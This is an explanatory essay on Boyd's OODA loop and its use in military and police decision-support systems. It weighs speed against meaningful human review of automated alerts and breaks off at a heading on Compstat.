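# The OODA loop in algorithmic policing: decision speed and human oversight

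## What Boyd's OODA loop says

The OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) is a model of how people and organisations make decisions under pressure. John Boyd (1927–1997), a United States Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, developed it from the mid-1970s to explain why some pilots and armies beat opponents of equal or greater strength. Software designers later used the loop to describe computer systems that help people decide. Police forces and their critics use it to argue about speed in algorithmic policing, the use of police software to forecast crime, score people, identify suspects or raise alerts. Such software can shorten the time between a piece of information and an officer's response, and critics argue that a person needs some of that time to catch the software's mistakes.

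Boyd left two versions of the model, a simple circle that he described in talks and a dense diagram that he drew near the end of his life. They have different implications for this dispute.

### The four steps in a dogfight

Suppose the pilot of an F-86, an American jet fighter of the Korean War, sees a Soviet-built MiG-15 closing on him from behind. He observes its distance, speed and angle, and checks his own airspeed and height. He then orients by working out what this means, using his training, his experience of earlier fights and what he knows of the MiG. An experienced pilot may recognise that the attacker is coming in too fast to follow a sudden hard turn. He decides to turn, and he acts by turning sharply and losing speed. The MiG shoots past, and the F-86 is now behind it. Both pilots face a new situation and have to start observing again.

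Vagle (2016) describes the steps in much the same way in *Tightening the OODA Loop*, a law article on police surveillance. In his account, the pilot uses orientation to narrow the possible decisions before he picks one. Two pilots with the same view of the same MiG can therefore make different decisions because they orient differently. A novice who reads the closing speed only as danger may dive away and miss his chance.

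### From Korea to "Patterns of Conflict"

Boyd flew 22 sorties in Korea, all as a wingman, and shot down no aircraft, as Vagle notes. He learned more from teaching. Grant Hammond, who edited Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), recounts that Boyd spent six years at the Air Force's Fighter Weapons School, where he had a standing bet of $40, which he never lost, that he could outmanoeuvre any challenger within 40 seconds. He then worked with the mathematician Tom Christie to compare how American and Soviet fighters performed at different speeds, altitudes and g-forces. This work led him to want a fighter that could lose and gain energy faster than its opponent while out-turning it. He called such abrupt changes "fast transients", and he spent his retirement extending the idea from aircraft to armies.

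Boyd's theory of orientation starts with a short essay, "Destruction and Creation", which he finished in September 1976. It describes how people build the mental pictures they use to make decisions. First they break existing concepts into parts, which Boyd called destructive deduction. Then they join parts from different concepts into something new, which he called creative induction. In a later briefing, he illustrated both steps by imagining a snowmobile made from the skis on a ski slope, a boat's outboard motor, a bicycle's handlebars and a toy tractor's rubber treads, with everything else discarded.

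Next, people check the new concept for consistency and compare it with what they see. Boyd thought that once a concept worked, people stopped looking for alternatives and only refined the one they had, while the mismatches between the concept and the world grew. He thought they could solve this problem by breaking the concept apart and building another with material from outside it.

Boyd supported this with three results from mathematics and physics. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system containing arithmetic includes truths that nobody can derive within the system, and that nobody can prove the system's consistency from within it. Werner Heisenberg showed that an observer cannot precisely determine a particle's velocity and position at the same time. Boyd wrote this as ΔV·ΔQ ≥ h/m, where ΔV is the uncertainty in velocity, ΔQ the uncertainty in position, h Planck's constant and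 m the mass. The second law of thermodynamics holds that disorder grows in a closed system.

Boyd's argument is weak as a proof about human thinking. Gödel's theorems concern formal systems, and the uncertainty principle's limit, h/m, is too small for anything as heavy as an aircraft to restrict what a pilot can know. These results and the second law of thermodynamics work better as analogies. Boyd does not need them for his practical claim that someone who only refines an existing picture will be slow to notice when it stops fitting.

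Boyd applied the argument to military history in "Patterns of Conflict", a briefing that he kept revising for about a decade. Slightly East of New (2010), a website devoted to Boyd's work, lists the December 1986 version at 185 slides and some 21,000 words. The briefing centers on tempo, the pace at which one side completes its decision cycles relative to an opponent. Boyd wrote that to win, a side should keep up "a faster tempo or rhythm" than its opponents or, better still, get inside their loop. His examples were the German Blitzkrieg against the Maginot Line in 1940, the F-86 against the MiG-15, and an Israeli raid in 1976.

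Tempo in that definition is relative. Boyd's stated aim was to compress one's own time and stretch out the adversary's, so a commander can gain tempo without moving any faster, by hiding his forces, feeding the enemy false signs or obstructing the enemy's movements.

Another briefing, "Organic Design for Command and Control" (1987), contains Boyd's fullest account of orientation. He defined it as the images and impressions of the world that people form from genetic heritage, cultural tradition, previous experience and unfolding circumstances. He called it the most important part of the loop because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. He recommended that commanders rely less on explicit orders, arguing that people who have trained together in varied situations come to see things alike and can act together without saying much.

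### The diagram of 1995, arrow by arrow

For most of this time Boyd had no diagram and, strictly speaking, no definition. Chet Richards, who turned Boyd's pencil draft into a computer graphic, reports in Slightly East of New's *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (2025) that the phrase "OODA loop" appears by itself on only five pages of the 319 slides Boyd made before his last briefing. Boyd defined it on none of them. As late as 1989, Boyd was describing a straight sequence of four steps, according to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*.

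Richards received the draft by post in early 1995, and he and Boyd discussed the arrows inside orientation at length. Boyd worried most about those from new information and previous experience to genetic heritage, and in the end he connected every element to every other in the drawing, which he called a "sketch". The resulting four-slide briefing, "The Essence of Winning and Losing", is dated 28 June 1995, though he kept revising it until January 1996.

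The sketch reads from left to right. Observation takes in outside information, unfolding circumstances and the observer's continuing interaction with the environment. An arrow marked "feed forward" leads from observation to orientation. A printing error cut off part of the drawing in the 2018 edition of Boyd's briefings, but the corrected version in Air University's *Errata* shows all five elements of orientation: genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experiences, new information, and "analyses/synthesis". "Analyses/synthesis" is the process of taking ideas apart and recombining them that Boyd described in his 1976 essay.

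Further feed-forward arrows run from orientation to decision and from decision to action. Boyd added "hypothesis" in brackets to the decision step and "test" to the action step. On this view, a decision is a guess about what will work, and the person who made it should expect to revise it.

Feedback arrows run from both decision and action back to observation. Action also changes the surroundings, which creates something new to observe. In the dogfight, the pilot who has decided to turn can watch for signs that the decision was wrong even before he turns. Once he turns, he feels how the aircraft responds, and a moment later he sees how the MiG reacts.

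The two remaining arrows are both labelled "implicit guidance and control", and both start at orientation. Slightly East of New's *The OODA Loop and Lean* traces one to observation and the other to action. The arrow to observation shows that expectations affect attention. For example, a pilot who expects an attack out of the sun looks towards the sun. The arrow to action bypasses decision. An experienced pilot can see the MiG and break at once, without comparing options, because his training has already linked the pattern to the response.

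Richards (2020), in *Boyd's OODA Loop*, holds that most actions in a conflict should flow directly from orientation, without explicit instructions. The simple circular diagram cannot represent this, because every cycle must pass through a decision.

In the full model, people can skip the explicit decision, and doing so is a mark of skill. This makes it harder to rely on a person at the "decide" step to keep a fast system in check. If Boyd and Richards are right about practised people, such a person may go from a familiar pattern to a familiar response without weighing the evidence. The quality of the response then depends on orientation, and Boyd accepted that the patterns in someone's head can be right or wrong.

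### What "getting inside" an opponent's loop means

Boyd never defined this phrase either. He came closest in "Patterns of Conflict", where he equated it with going through the four steps "more inconspicuously, more quickly, and with more irregularity" than the opponent. Speed is one of these three conditions. A side that acts fast but always in the same way is easy to predict and fails the other two.

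Richards explains the idea as changing the situation faster than the opponent can understand it. In the dogfight, the F-86 pilot turns, reverses and turns again. By the time the MiG pilot works out a response to each move, the F-86 has changed position. After several rounds he no longer trusts his reading of the fight, and he freezes or flails. Richards compares this to the state of mind of a mouse after a cat has played with it for 15 or 20 seconds. Boyd wanted this kind of confusion and panic to spread through an enemy army until it could no longer work as a unit.

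Deception is part of Boyd's method. Richards connects it with an old Chinese distinction between *cheng*, the move an opponent expects, and *chi*, the surprise that follows. A commander using both may wait a long time, encourage the enemy's expectations, and then strike suddenly, so his average speed overall can be low.

All this assumes an enemy. Richards warns that in business or politics, where customers or voters decide the outcome, the same conduct may be irrelevant or may offend the people whose support is needed. His warning applies with some force to any public service that adopts the phrase "OODA loop", since its staff deal mostly with people who are not opponents.

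### Faster cycles or better orientation

In the popular reading, both sides go through the same cycle and the faster one wins. Frans Osinga, a Dutch officer and scholar who wrote a dissertation on Boyd in 2005, described this as the usual interpretation and predicted that Boyd's name would stay attached to it. Vagle openly adopts this reading, using only the loop's most basic form. He says that, according to Boyd, the goal of any military organisation is "tightening" the loop by going through it faster.

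Richards rejects this reading, but first grants the best argument against the circle, which comes from Jim Storr, a British officer. Storr calculated that an army division needs at least 12 hours to plan an operation and about 24 to carry it out, so its loop should last at least 36 hours. Yet divisions in the Gulf War reacted much faster. Storr concluded that observation, orientation and action go on continuously, with occasional decisions, and that there is no OODA loop. Richards replies that Boyd never drew the circle that Storr attacked. This reply works for the 1995 sketch, in which information can flow along several paths at once, but it is weaker for the version that Boyd described aloud until at least 1989.

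Richards and Osinga consider orientation the most important part of the loop. On their reading, the outcome depends on whose picture of the situation is more accurate and whose breaks down. Raska (2025) follows them in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, writing that for Boyd the advantage came from shaping and disrupting an adversary's orientation, not from speed alone. Slowness can even be an advantage. Richards mentions insurgents who deliberately prolong a war, and a 1995 study of car design which found that developers finished sooner when they delayed decisions, because they did not have to reopen them later.

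The management writer Venkatesh Rao makes the same point more bluntly in *The Use and Misuse of the OODA Loop*, published in Contraptions. He argues that anyone can make a simple feedback process run faster, but it is hard to build one whose tempo varies to suit the circumstances.

Boyd's texts strongly support the emphasis on orientation, but Richards overstates the case when he writes that Boyd never claimed a decisive advantage for the faster loop. The sentence quoted above from "Patterns of Conflict" ties winning to a faster tempo. Boyd ranked tempo below getting inside the opponent's loop, which also involved speed. The fair summary is that Boyd wanted speed to serve a sound orientation, and that he gave orientation more weight as he got older.

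Evidence from air combat does not settle whether speed or orientation matters more. Hammond's introduction to Boyd puts the American kill ratio against MiGs at ten to one in Korea and close to one to one in Vietnam, but the aircraft, missiles and pilots' preparation all differed between the wars. The US Navy's Top Gun programme of 1969 is a better case for orientation. It gave pilots realistic practice in air combat, and Raska reports that their results improved dramatically. But practice also makes pilots quicker, so the gain cannot be credited to orientation alone.

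According to *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*, an article on the air power site Balloons to Drones, Boyd's final diagram has had little influence, whereas the earlier, simpler version spread widely. A police manager or software vendor who invokes the OODA loop therefore probably means the simple circle.

### Is the model too vague to test?

Another objection to the OODA loop is that it is too vague to test, and the writings of Boyd's defenders give this objection some support. Richards says that anyone who produces confusion and collapse in an opponent is operating inside the opponent's loop, however one draws the loop. If so, the claim that getting inside an opponent's loop brings victory is close to true by definition, and no battle could count against it.

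Richards cites Biddle's work on engagements since 1900, which found that the larger force won about 60% of the time and the more technologically advanced force about half the time. These figures suggest that something other than size and equipment decides many battles, but they do not show that it is orientation.

Rao accepts much of this criticism. He compares the loop to Freud's ego and id, saying that Boyd's followers turned it into a fixed doctrine before anyone had the evidence to support one. But he defends the four steps as a drawing language for describing how a particular person or organisation is deciding at a particular moment, and he thinks both critics and users misunderstand this. In one of his drawings, there is no orientation step and the system runs on routine feedback alone, which takes little effort but is risky. In another, an adversary steers the decision-maker's actions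 by giving him a false picture of the situation. Richards similarly calls the 1995 sketch a first model for others to adapt.

Under this defence, the loop is a vocabulary, not a theory that predicts who will win. That is a reasonable position, but it means nobody can cite Boyd as proof that a faster police response is better or worse. Researchers can test narrower claims that the loop helps them state, such as the claim that people under time pressure miss more of a machine's errors.

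### Three things that people call a "loop"

A decision-support system is software that gathers, ranks or interprets information, or recommends an action, for the person who formally makes the decision. An alert is an automated notice that a face, number plate, sound or object may require police action. Meaningful human review is a check by a person who has the time, information, competence and authority to change the outcome.

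Discussions of algorithmic policing systems use the word "loop" in three senses, and arguments go wrong when writers switch between them. The OODA loop is Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. It describes how someone arrives at an action, whether or not a computer is involved.

"Human in the loop" refers to a person's place in a control process. Suppose a roadside camera reads a number plate and software matches it to a list of stolen cars. If an officer in the control room must approve the match before any patrol hears of it, that officer is in the loop. If the alert goes straight to the patrols unless a supervisor cancels it, the supervisor is on the loop. When the person does nothing, the patrols receive the alert only in the second arrangement.

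In a data feedback loop, a system's outputs shape the data it later receives. If software sends patrols to one street, the officers there will record more offences on that street, and the software may then use those records to send patrols back. This can happen over months, even when a person approves every patrol.

Boyd's model helps explain why including a person in the control process does not amount to meaningful review. An officer with a few seconds, a blurred photograph and a button marked "confirm" is in the loop and has the authority to stop the alert. But if he has learned from experience that the machine is usually right, he may go straight from orientation to action, as an arrow in Boyd's diagram shows, and press the button before considering whether this match is wrong.

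## How the loop became a model of decision-support systems

From the late 1990s, military planners and engineers used Boyd's loop as a list of jobs for information systems. Sensors would observe, software would help people orient, and networks would carry decisions to those who had to act. *Why The OODA Loop Is Forever*, an analysis from the US government watchdog group POGO, describes OODA as "the action cycle of a system, not a person". On that view, the step from people to machines seems small because a system can include machines.

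The new use favoured speed, however. An engineer can easily time how long software takes to find a vehicle in a video, but measuring how well an officer understands what the vehicle is doing there is much harder. A specification based on the loop can therefore reward fast cycles, even though Boyd gave more weight to orientation.

### Network-centric warfare

Network-centric warfare is the idea that forces gain a large advantage by sharing sensor data over a common network, instead of each ship, aircraft or unit relying mainly on its own. Cebrowski, a US Navy vice admiral, and Garstka presented it in *Network Centric Warfare* (1998), published in the US Naval Institute's magazine, *Proceedings*. They popularised two loosely defined phrases. "Speed of command" means roughly how quickly a force turns information into action. "Self-synchronisation" means that units coordinate with each other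 from a shared picture, without waiting for orders from above.

Raska counts Boyd's ideas among the influences on this work, which was meant to speed up decision cycles. Its supporters argued that networks would let American forces get inside an enemy's OODA loop.

The US Defense Department set out the reasoning as a chain of causes in a 2001 report to Congress, which AFCEA, a military communications and electronics association, summarises. Networks improve information sharing, which improves the quality of the information and gives everyone a similar awareness of the situation. That awareness lets units coordinate themselves and commanders act faster, which makes the force much more effective.

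Suppose an island hides a boat from one patrol ship but not from another. Without a network, the second ship's crew report the boat by radio and the first ship's crew plot its position by hand. A network shows the boat on both ships' screens almost at once, which saves the first captain several minutes of observation. But he still has to work out what the boat is doing, and if someone on the second ship has mislabelled a fishing boat as a smuggler, the mistake reaches him just as quickly.

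The weakest step in the Pentagon's chain is therefore the one from shared information to shared awareness. Two captains looking at the same screen can orient differently, just as two pilots can. A network gives them the same data but not the shared training that Boyd relied on for a common outlook. More data can also slow them down, since someone has to interpret it.

T. X. Hammes, a US Marine colonel, criticized the idea on different grounds in *War Isn't A Rational Business*. He took Cebrowski and Garstka to be promising dominance so complete that enemies would have to submit, and pointed out that they supported this with studies of how businesses used information systems. The comparison is weak because an enemy has good reason to jam a military's information systems or feed them false data, while a shop's competitors do not normally do this to its tills or stock system.

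### The four functions of automation

Network-centric warfare did not specify which jobs a machine should do and which a person should keep. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, framed this question more precisely. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided an automated system's work into four functions. They based these on stages of human information processing, not on Boyd's loop, but the functions correspond fairly well to the loop's stages. The table uses the earlier example of a roadside camera used to find stolen cars.

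| Boyd's step | Function | Stolen-car camera |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Information acquisition | The camera photographs a number plate |
| Orient, in part | Information analysis | Software reads the plate and compares it with a list of stolen cars |
| Decide | Decision selection | Software recommends sending a particular patrol |
| Act | Action implementation | The system sends the car's location to that patrol |

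The model's main advantage is that designers can automate each function to a different degree. They might let the software collect and compare every license plate but leave a dispatcher to decide whether to send anyone. Describing a system as "automated", or as having a human in the loop, does not specify which functions are automated or how far.

Parasuraman and his co-authors also warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. A dispatcher who used to read plates now watches a machine read them, which calls for different skills. Designers therefore need to ask how a system affects the operator's workload and awareness of the situation, and whether it makes the operator complacent or lets their skills decay.

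### The ten levels, and the limited time to veto

For decisions and actions, Parasuraman and colleagues used a scale of ten levels, which Sheridan had developed earlier with William Verplank. In plain words, the levels are:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
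5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then goes ahead.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether to inform the person.
10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

The change from level 5 to level 6 matters most for human oversight because it moves the person from "in the loop" to "on the loop". At level 6, the system goes ahead unless the person objects, even if they are busy with something else.

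Whether the dispatcher can use his veto depends on how long a check takes. Suppose the system will send a patrol after 20 seconds unless he cancels. He needs 5 seconds to notice the alert, 10 to compare the photograph with the plate number, and another 10 to find out whether the list of stolen cars is up to date. The check takes 25 seconds, so the patrol sets off before he has finished. A 30-second limit would be enough for one alert, but if two arrive together, he has only 5 seconds left for the second alert when he finishes the first.

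A higher level of automation does not always mean weaker review, because the level only describes what happens if the person does nothing. A supervisor with a day to veto a proposed action and a full file to read may check it better than an officer who must approve an alert before a car drives out of sight.

Some researchers also question how well such scales predict what people do. In response to another researcher's critique, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They want researchers to study the problems designers face in real workplaces instead of artificial tasks. The levels remain a useful vocabulary for design, but designers cannot infer from a system's level that its operator will stay alert.

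### What data analysis leaves out of orientation

The table above matches information analysis with only part of orientation, leaving out the heritage, culture and experience that affect how a person interprets the results.

The camera software may read a plate correctly and find it on the list of stolen cars. It will report a match, but a dispatcher may remember that the owner got the car back last week and that the list often lags by several days, so this is probably a family driving their own car. Engineers should add a feed of recovered vehicles, but someone first has to realise that the list lags.

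Orientation also guides observation, and an expert whom Raska interviewed in 2023 described how this can go wrong in military intelligence. Analysts point their sensors according to what they have already analysed, and they analyse what they believe they need to know. Faster software can repeat this cycle many times without showing them anything they weren't already looking for.

Boyd thought that when people's picture of the world no longer fitted, they could break it up and build another. Software that sorts images into "car", "van" and "lorry" will normally put an unfamiliar vehicle into one of those groups. Designers can add a test that flags unfamiliar inputs, but a person or another system must then work out why the input is unfamiliar and whether the categories still make sense.

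### Early attempts to build the loop into software

Engineers also complained that Boyd's model gave them too little to build. In *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Intelligence*, Leslie Blaha, a researcher at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, reviews their attempts to fix this. Blaha explains that critics in the field of military command thought the loop described decisions without specifying the processes behind them.

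Robert Rousseau and Richard Breton proposed a modified loop in 2004. They renamed the four steps data gathering, situation understanding, action selection and action implementation, and gave each one a process, a state and a control. The new names are close to those of the four functions in the 2000 automation model. By this point, a programmer could build the loop into a software agent.

Other researchers changed the structure of the loop. In 2005 Berndt Brehmer added delays, because a commander's orders take time to have an effect and reports of that effect take time to return. In 2006 David Bryant argued that small additions were not enough and proposed replacing the loop with "critique, explore, compare, adapt". People using his model state explicitly what they think is happening, look for information that tests it, and compare the two. This still preserves much of what Boyd wrote in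 1976 about checking a concept against the world.

### Blaha's machine loop

Blaha proposed a separate OODA loop for machines. It has the same four steps and arrows as Boyd's sketch, but the orientation step contains different things. She replaces genetic heritage with the design of the computer's chips, cultural traditions with its operating system, and previous experience with "machine intelligence", which covers algorithms, databases and whatever a model has learned from training. She keeps new information and analysis/synthesis, although machines handle them in their own way.

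A decision-support system observes continuously, as fast as its sensors and connections allow, and can make several decisions at once. Its actions mostly affect its own processing and what appears on the user's screen, though it can also move a camera or a vehicle. The system can therefore complete many loops of its own before a person sees anything. By then it may already have made decisions about what the person will consider, such as discarding thousands of images, enlarging one and placing it at the top of a list.

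The parallels with human orientation are loose. An operating system sets the formats and languages in which software runs, but it has little effect on whether an image classifier labels a person as suspicious. The training examples, the labels people gave them and the score at which the system raises an alert matter much more. Blaha's diagram could include some of these under machine intelligence, but comparing an operating system to a culture draws attention away from them.

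Blaha would also give the machine a model of its user. Her example is a future aircraft whose computers track more than 1,000 streams of data about the aircraft and estimate whether the pilot is short of oxygen or under stress. The machine could then adapt to what the pilot can handle. In an office, a similar system might hold back routine alerts when an operator has too many. This could protect the operator's time for review, but the machine would then determine which alerts he misses.

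### Joining the human loop to the machine loop

Blaha describes two ways to combine the loops. In one, the concurrent arrangement, the person and the machine work in parallel and send each other messages. Each uses the other's messages as one source of information among several. They can work at different speeds, but a message may go unused for some time.

In the integrated arrangement, each loop feeds directly into the other. The person observes the machine's decisions and actions, and the person's actions become input for the machine. This is common in work such as managing satellites or defending computer networks, where people cannot see events directly. If either the person or the machine is absent, the joint process stops, unless the designers have allowed both to go back to working in parallel.

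To review a match independently, a dispatcher needs evidence that does not come from the matching software, such as a live camera feed, a witness's account or the original theft report. If he sees only the match and a score, he depends on the system he is supposed to check. Blaha wants the machine to show its decisions as well as its actions, with an explanation suited to the user. This would help, but an explanation from the same system is still weaker evidence than an independent source.

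Blaha blames most failures of human-machine teams on "out-of-the-loop" errors, in which a person loses track of what the machine is doing and cannot step in effectively. She adds that the machine can be out of the loop too, because it may never receive information the person has or may have a wrong model of how the person behaves. Her paper gives designers specific places to look for a failure, but it is conceptual and reports no experiment, so it cannot establish how common each failure is or which arrangement works better.

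### The case for compressing every step

Blaha kept a person in the loop as a teammate. Raska made a more radical forecast in *Will AI-Driven “Super-OODA Loops” Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?* (2025), a commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. He argues that technology already shortens all four steps. Networked sensors observe, software finds patterns, decision aids recommend actions, and automated systems carry them out. Over the next two decades he expects "Super OODA Loops" in which AI systems predict an opponent's moves, update their picture of the situation and act under preset rules, often without human approval. In his view, some threats leave too little time for a person to respond.

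Raska's main evidence comes from Ukraine, where he reports that AI takes seconds to process drone footage that might take people hours. This saves a lot of time on finding and sorting things in images. But Raska gives no error rates for the software, and faster sorting does not show that anyone understood the situation better.

Saving time on analysis also makes the human decision a larger share of the cycle. Suppose analysts take two hours to review footage and a commander then takes ten minutes to decide. If software does the analysts' work in seconds, the cycle falls from 130 minutes to just over ten. The commander still takes ten minutes, but that is now nearly all of the cycle instead of about 8%, so anyone who wants a faster cycle has to cut into his time. Automating the observation step can therefore put pressure on human review even if nobody planned to weaken it.

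*The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, a 2026 opinion piece in the US national security site The Cipher Brief, makes this pressure explicit. It argues that a person at the decide step limits speed, and that rivals may refuse to accept that limit. Its evidence comes from cybersecurity, where an industry tracker measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack using it. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026.

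These figures are good evidence that defenders cannot wait a month to approve a repair, but they do not show that removing people produces better decisions, since an automatic repair can also break a working system. Much depends on whether the action is reversible. A company might let software disconnect a suspicious computer at once and have a technician reconnect it an hour later if the alarm was false. An irreversible action needs a check beforehand. The opinion piece supports autonomy only for a narrow class of decisions and leaves most others to people. It also casts doubt on whether the people nominally in the loop are doing anything.

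Raska was more cautious in the policy note he published three months after his RSIS commentary. He wrote that "super" referred to the scale and speed of the cycles and was not praise, and that the concept was still largely academic. He also warned that systems that leave orientation to opaque algorithms may work well in controlled conditions but fail when an opponent surprises or deceives them.

### Whether machines can orient and judge

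Raska nevertheless expects machines to take over much of orientation. In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, the political scientist Johnson (2022) argues that they cannot do so reliably in war. He accepts that AI can make useful predictions in other fields, but distinguishes prediction from judgement. For example, software might estimate a 5% chance that a bridge will collapse under a convoy, but a commander must still judge whether arriving an hour earlier is worth that risk.

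According to Johnson, military judgement requires understanding a commander's intentions, the law, and ethical responsibilities, and machines lack this understanding. He adds that war is hard to predict because the enemy reacts to what one does. A model that has learned an opponent's habits from past battles may fail once the opponent knows about the model. He therefore thinks wider use of AI will make human involvement more important.

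Johnson also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in complex organisations. Perrow worried most about systems that are both complex, meaning their parts affect each other in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, meaning a failure in one part spreads before anyone can respond. Faster links between sensors, software and action tighten the coupling. A delay for human review loosens it, which is a reason to keep some delays even when the reviewer rarely finds a mistake.

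Part of Johnson's argument, which is mainly theoretical, concerns whether machines are able to orient. He wrote in 2022, and newer systems may interpret unfamiliar situations much better than those he had in mind, so a flat claim that machines "cannot" orient is risky. People orient badly too, as Boyd's own account of failing mental pictures shows. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare people, machines and mixed teams given the same information and time.

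The argument about responsibility is stronger. Even if a system estimated every risk correctly, someone would still have to decide which risks were acceptable and answer for the result, and more accurate predictions would not determine who that should be.

Johnson also considers automation generally an asset when the information is good and the judgement required is precise and fairly predictable. Checking whether two clear strings of characters match meets these conditions, but inferring from someone's movements that he is about to commit a crime does not. These conditions are more useful than a general verdict on AI because one can apply them to each function of a system separately.

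### Bad inputs at higher speed

Owen Daniels, a defence analyst, raised another objection in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* (2021), an essay for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a military research centre in Germany. He argues that a focus on speed neglects the quality and timing of decisions. The best moment to act may come later, and a side that completes its own cycles too quickly can lose track of what its opponent is doing. He also warns that commanders may wrongly assume that the opponent thinks as they do.

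Daniels adds that rapid action can make the effects of bad information worse. This could happen because people have less time to notice an error before someone acts on it, or because faster systems pass on more errors. Suppose one in ten reports is wrong. An analyst who handles ten reports an hour passes on about one error, while software with the same error rate that handles 1,000 an hour passes on about 100. The person checking the reports can read no faster than before, so far more errors get past them.

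Better software can offset this. With an error rate of one in 1,000, it would pass on about one error an hour, the same as the analyst, while handling 100 times as many reports. So Daniels's warning is right only under certain conditions, and a buyer needs to know the software's error rate as well as its speed. Some of his technical points, such as the poor performance of image recognition outside familiar conditions, describe systems of 2021 and are probably out of date, but his points about timing and checking do not depend on them.

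Daniels cites a 2020 wargame by the research organisation RAND as evidence that fast reactions between opponents are dangerous. Its results suggested that widespread AI and autonomous systems could escalate a crisis by accident. The machines in the game also responded poorly when the other side signalled that it wanted to de-escalate. A wargame's outcome depends on its rules and its players' choices, however, so this one identifies a plausible failure without showing how likely it is.

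Recent writers add problems inside the decision-maker's organisation. In *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, Mackiewicz (2026) lists fabricated outputs, misclassifications and opaque reasoning among AI's weaknesses, and adds that stress and pressure from superiors make decisions less reliable when time is short. Later experiments test a closely related claim about automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine despite contrary evidence.

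In *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1*, Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) point out that the situation keeps changing while people decide. An observation that was accurate at the start may be out of date by the time they act, and a long review may outlast the chance to act at all. This is a good argument against unlimited deliberation, but also against a fast system that acts on one early observation and does not check again. A short review that includes a fresh observation may be better than either.

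### Deciding before the event

Sam White, of the US Army War College, accepts that some decisions are now too fast for human approval and asks what people can do beforehand. *Untying the OODA Loop* (White, 2026), published in the college's online journal War Room, describes three stages in the loop's collapse. First, machines merge observation and orientation into "recognition" by giving a person a finished picture. Then they anticipate what may happen next. Finally, they "predict-act", which means they act when their confidence in a prediction passes a preset threshold, without anyone making a decision in between. White says this already happens in some air defences.

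A reader's comment below the essay disputes the first stage, arguing that a finished picture is only better-organised observation and that orientation is what makes a person question it. White likens automated recognition to the work of Gary Klein, a psychologist who found that experienced people often recognise a pattern and respond without comparing options. The commenter replies that Klein's experts also notice when something expected is missing, imagine how an action might go wrong, and build an explanation of what they see. Software that only matches patterns does none of this. The objection is closer to Boyd's account than White's summary is, but it does not undermine White's warning about automatic action.

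White illustrates the danger with the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, in which he says trading algorithms wiped out roughly a trillion dollars of value within minutes. He fears that two opposing military systems could react to each other in the same way. The crash shows that automated systems can interact faster than people can intervene, but markets differ too much from armies for it to show how often military systems would do so.

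His main remedy is for commanders to set the confidence threshold according to the situation, demanding near-certainty in an ambiguous crisis and accepting less when a delay could be fatal. To calculate the threshold, let *p* be the probability that a threat is real, *F* the harm from acting on a false alarm, and *M* the harm from missing a real threat. Acting is better than waiting when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). The system should therefore act only when *p* is above 90% if a false alarm is nine times as harmful as a miss, but above 10% if the reverse is true.

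The calculation works only if the confidence score is an accurate probability. In unfamiliar conditions, a system may report 95% confidence and be right only 80% of the time. With a threshold of 90%, it would act when it should wait. The calculation also depends on judgements about how much harm each kind of error does, and the people harmed by a false alarm are often not those who choose the threshold.

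White also recommends having specialist teams try to fool the system before an enemy does, and adding automatic circuit-breakers to stop it when something looks wrong. Commanders would order random audits in which staff reconstruct by hand the reasoning behind a machine's plan. These measures can expose a badly designed rule and help staff keep their skills, but they do not provide meaningful human review of each case, because the system acts as soon as the score passes the threshold. The person who set that threshold may have chosen it carefully months earlier and know nothing about the current case.

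## How police adopted the loop and what speed has gained them

Police departments use Boyd's loop on three timescales. Trainers apply it to the few seconds in which an officer reacts to an attack. Managers follow a similar cycle over a week, moving patrols towards new crime problems. In live operations, dispatchers, analysts and drone pilots try to shorten the minutes between an emergency call and the arrival of help. Saving half a second can matter a great deal to an officer facing a knife, but it doesn't help a commander plan next week's patrols.

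### Training officers to react

Amaury Murgado, a special operations lieutenant in Florida, calls police decision-making "a battle for time" in Police Magazine's *Why the OODA Loop is Still Relevant* (2013). He teaches the popular, circular version of the loop, in which the person with the faster reactions usually wins and an officer can either speed up his own decisions or slow down the other person's. Murgado dates the loop to the late 1950s, well before Boyd developed it.

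In his method, officers repeat a handful of moves until they can perform them without thinking, which takes the decision step out of the cycle. Boyd's 1995 sketch allows for this with an arrow from orientation straight to action. Murgado also notes that an officer with too little practice may know only one response and stick to it even when it isn't working.

In *The OODA Loop*, Lindsey Bertomen, a retired police officer, applies the model to an attacker who charges at an officer. Bertomen starts from police lieutenant Dennis Tueller's estimate that a person can run 21 feet in 1.5 seconds, about the time an officer needs to draw a gun and fire accurately. But that time covers only the "act" step. When Bertomen tested how far a suspect could run before the officer could respond, the distance was generally 30 to 32 feet. At Tueller's running speed of 14 feet per second, the extra distance takes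 about 0.7 seconds, roughly the time the officer spends seeing the attack and making sense of it.

Bertomen recommends practising a set response and moving diagonally, so that the attacker has to reorient while running. He also describes saving time on the way to dangerous calls by asking dispatchers to move an ambulance nearby before anyone knew whether he needed it. This left him one less decision to make during the emergency, and the ambulance could leave if nobody was hurt.

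Police trainers disagree about the loop much as Boyd's other readers do. Wyllie's *Rethinking the OODA Loop*, a discussion with the police instructor Duane Wolfe, describes orientation as the most critical part. The articles by Murgado and Bertomen draw on experience and drills. Neither compares injuries or shootings among officers trained in different ways, so they make a plausible case for practising fast reactions but don't show how much it helps on duty.

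### Compstat's weekly cycle

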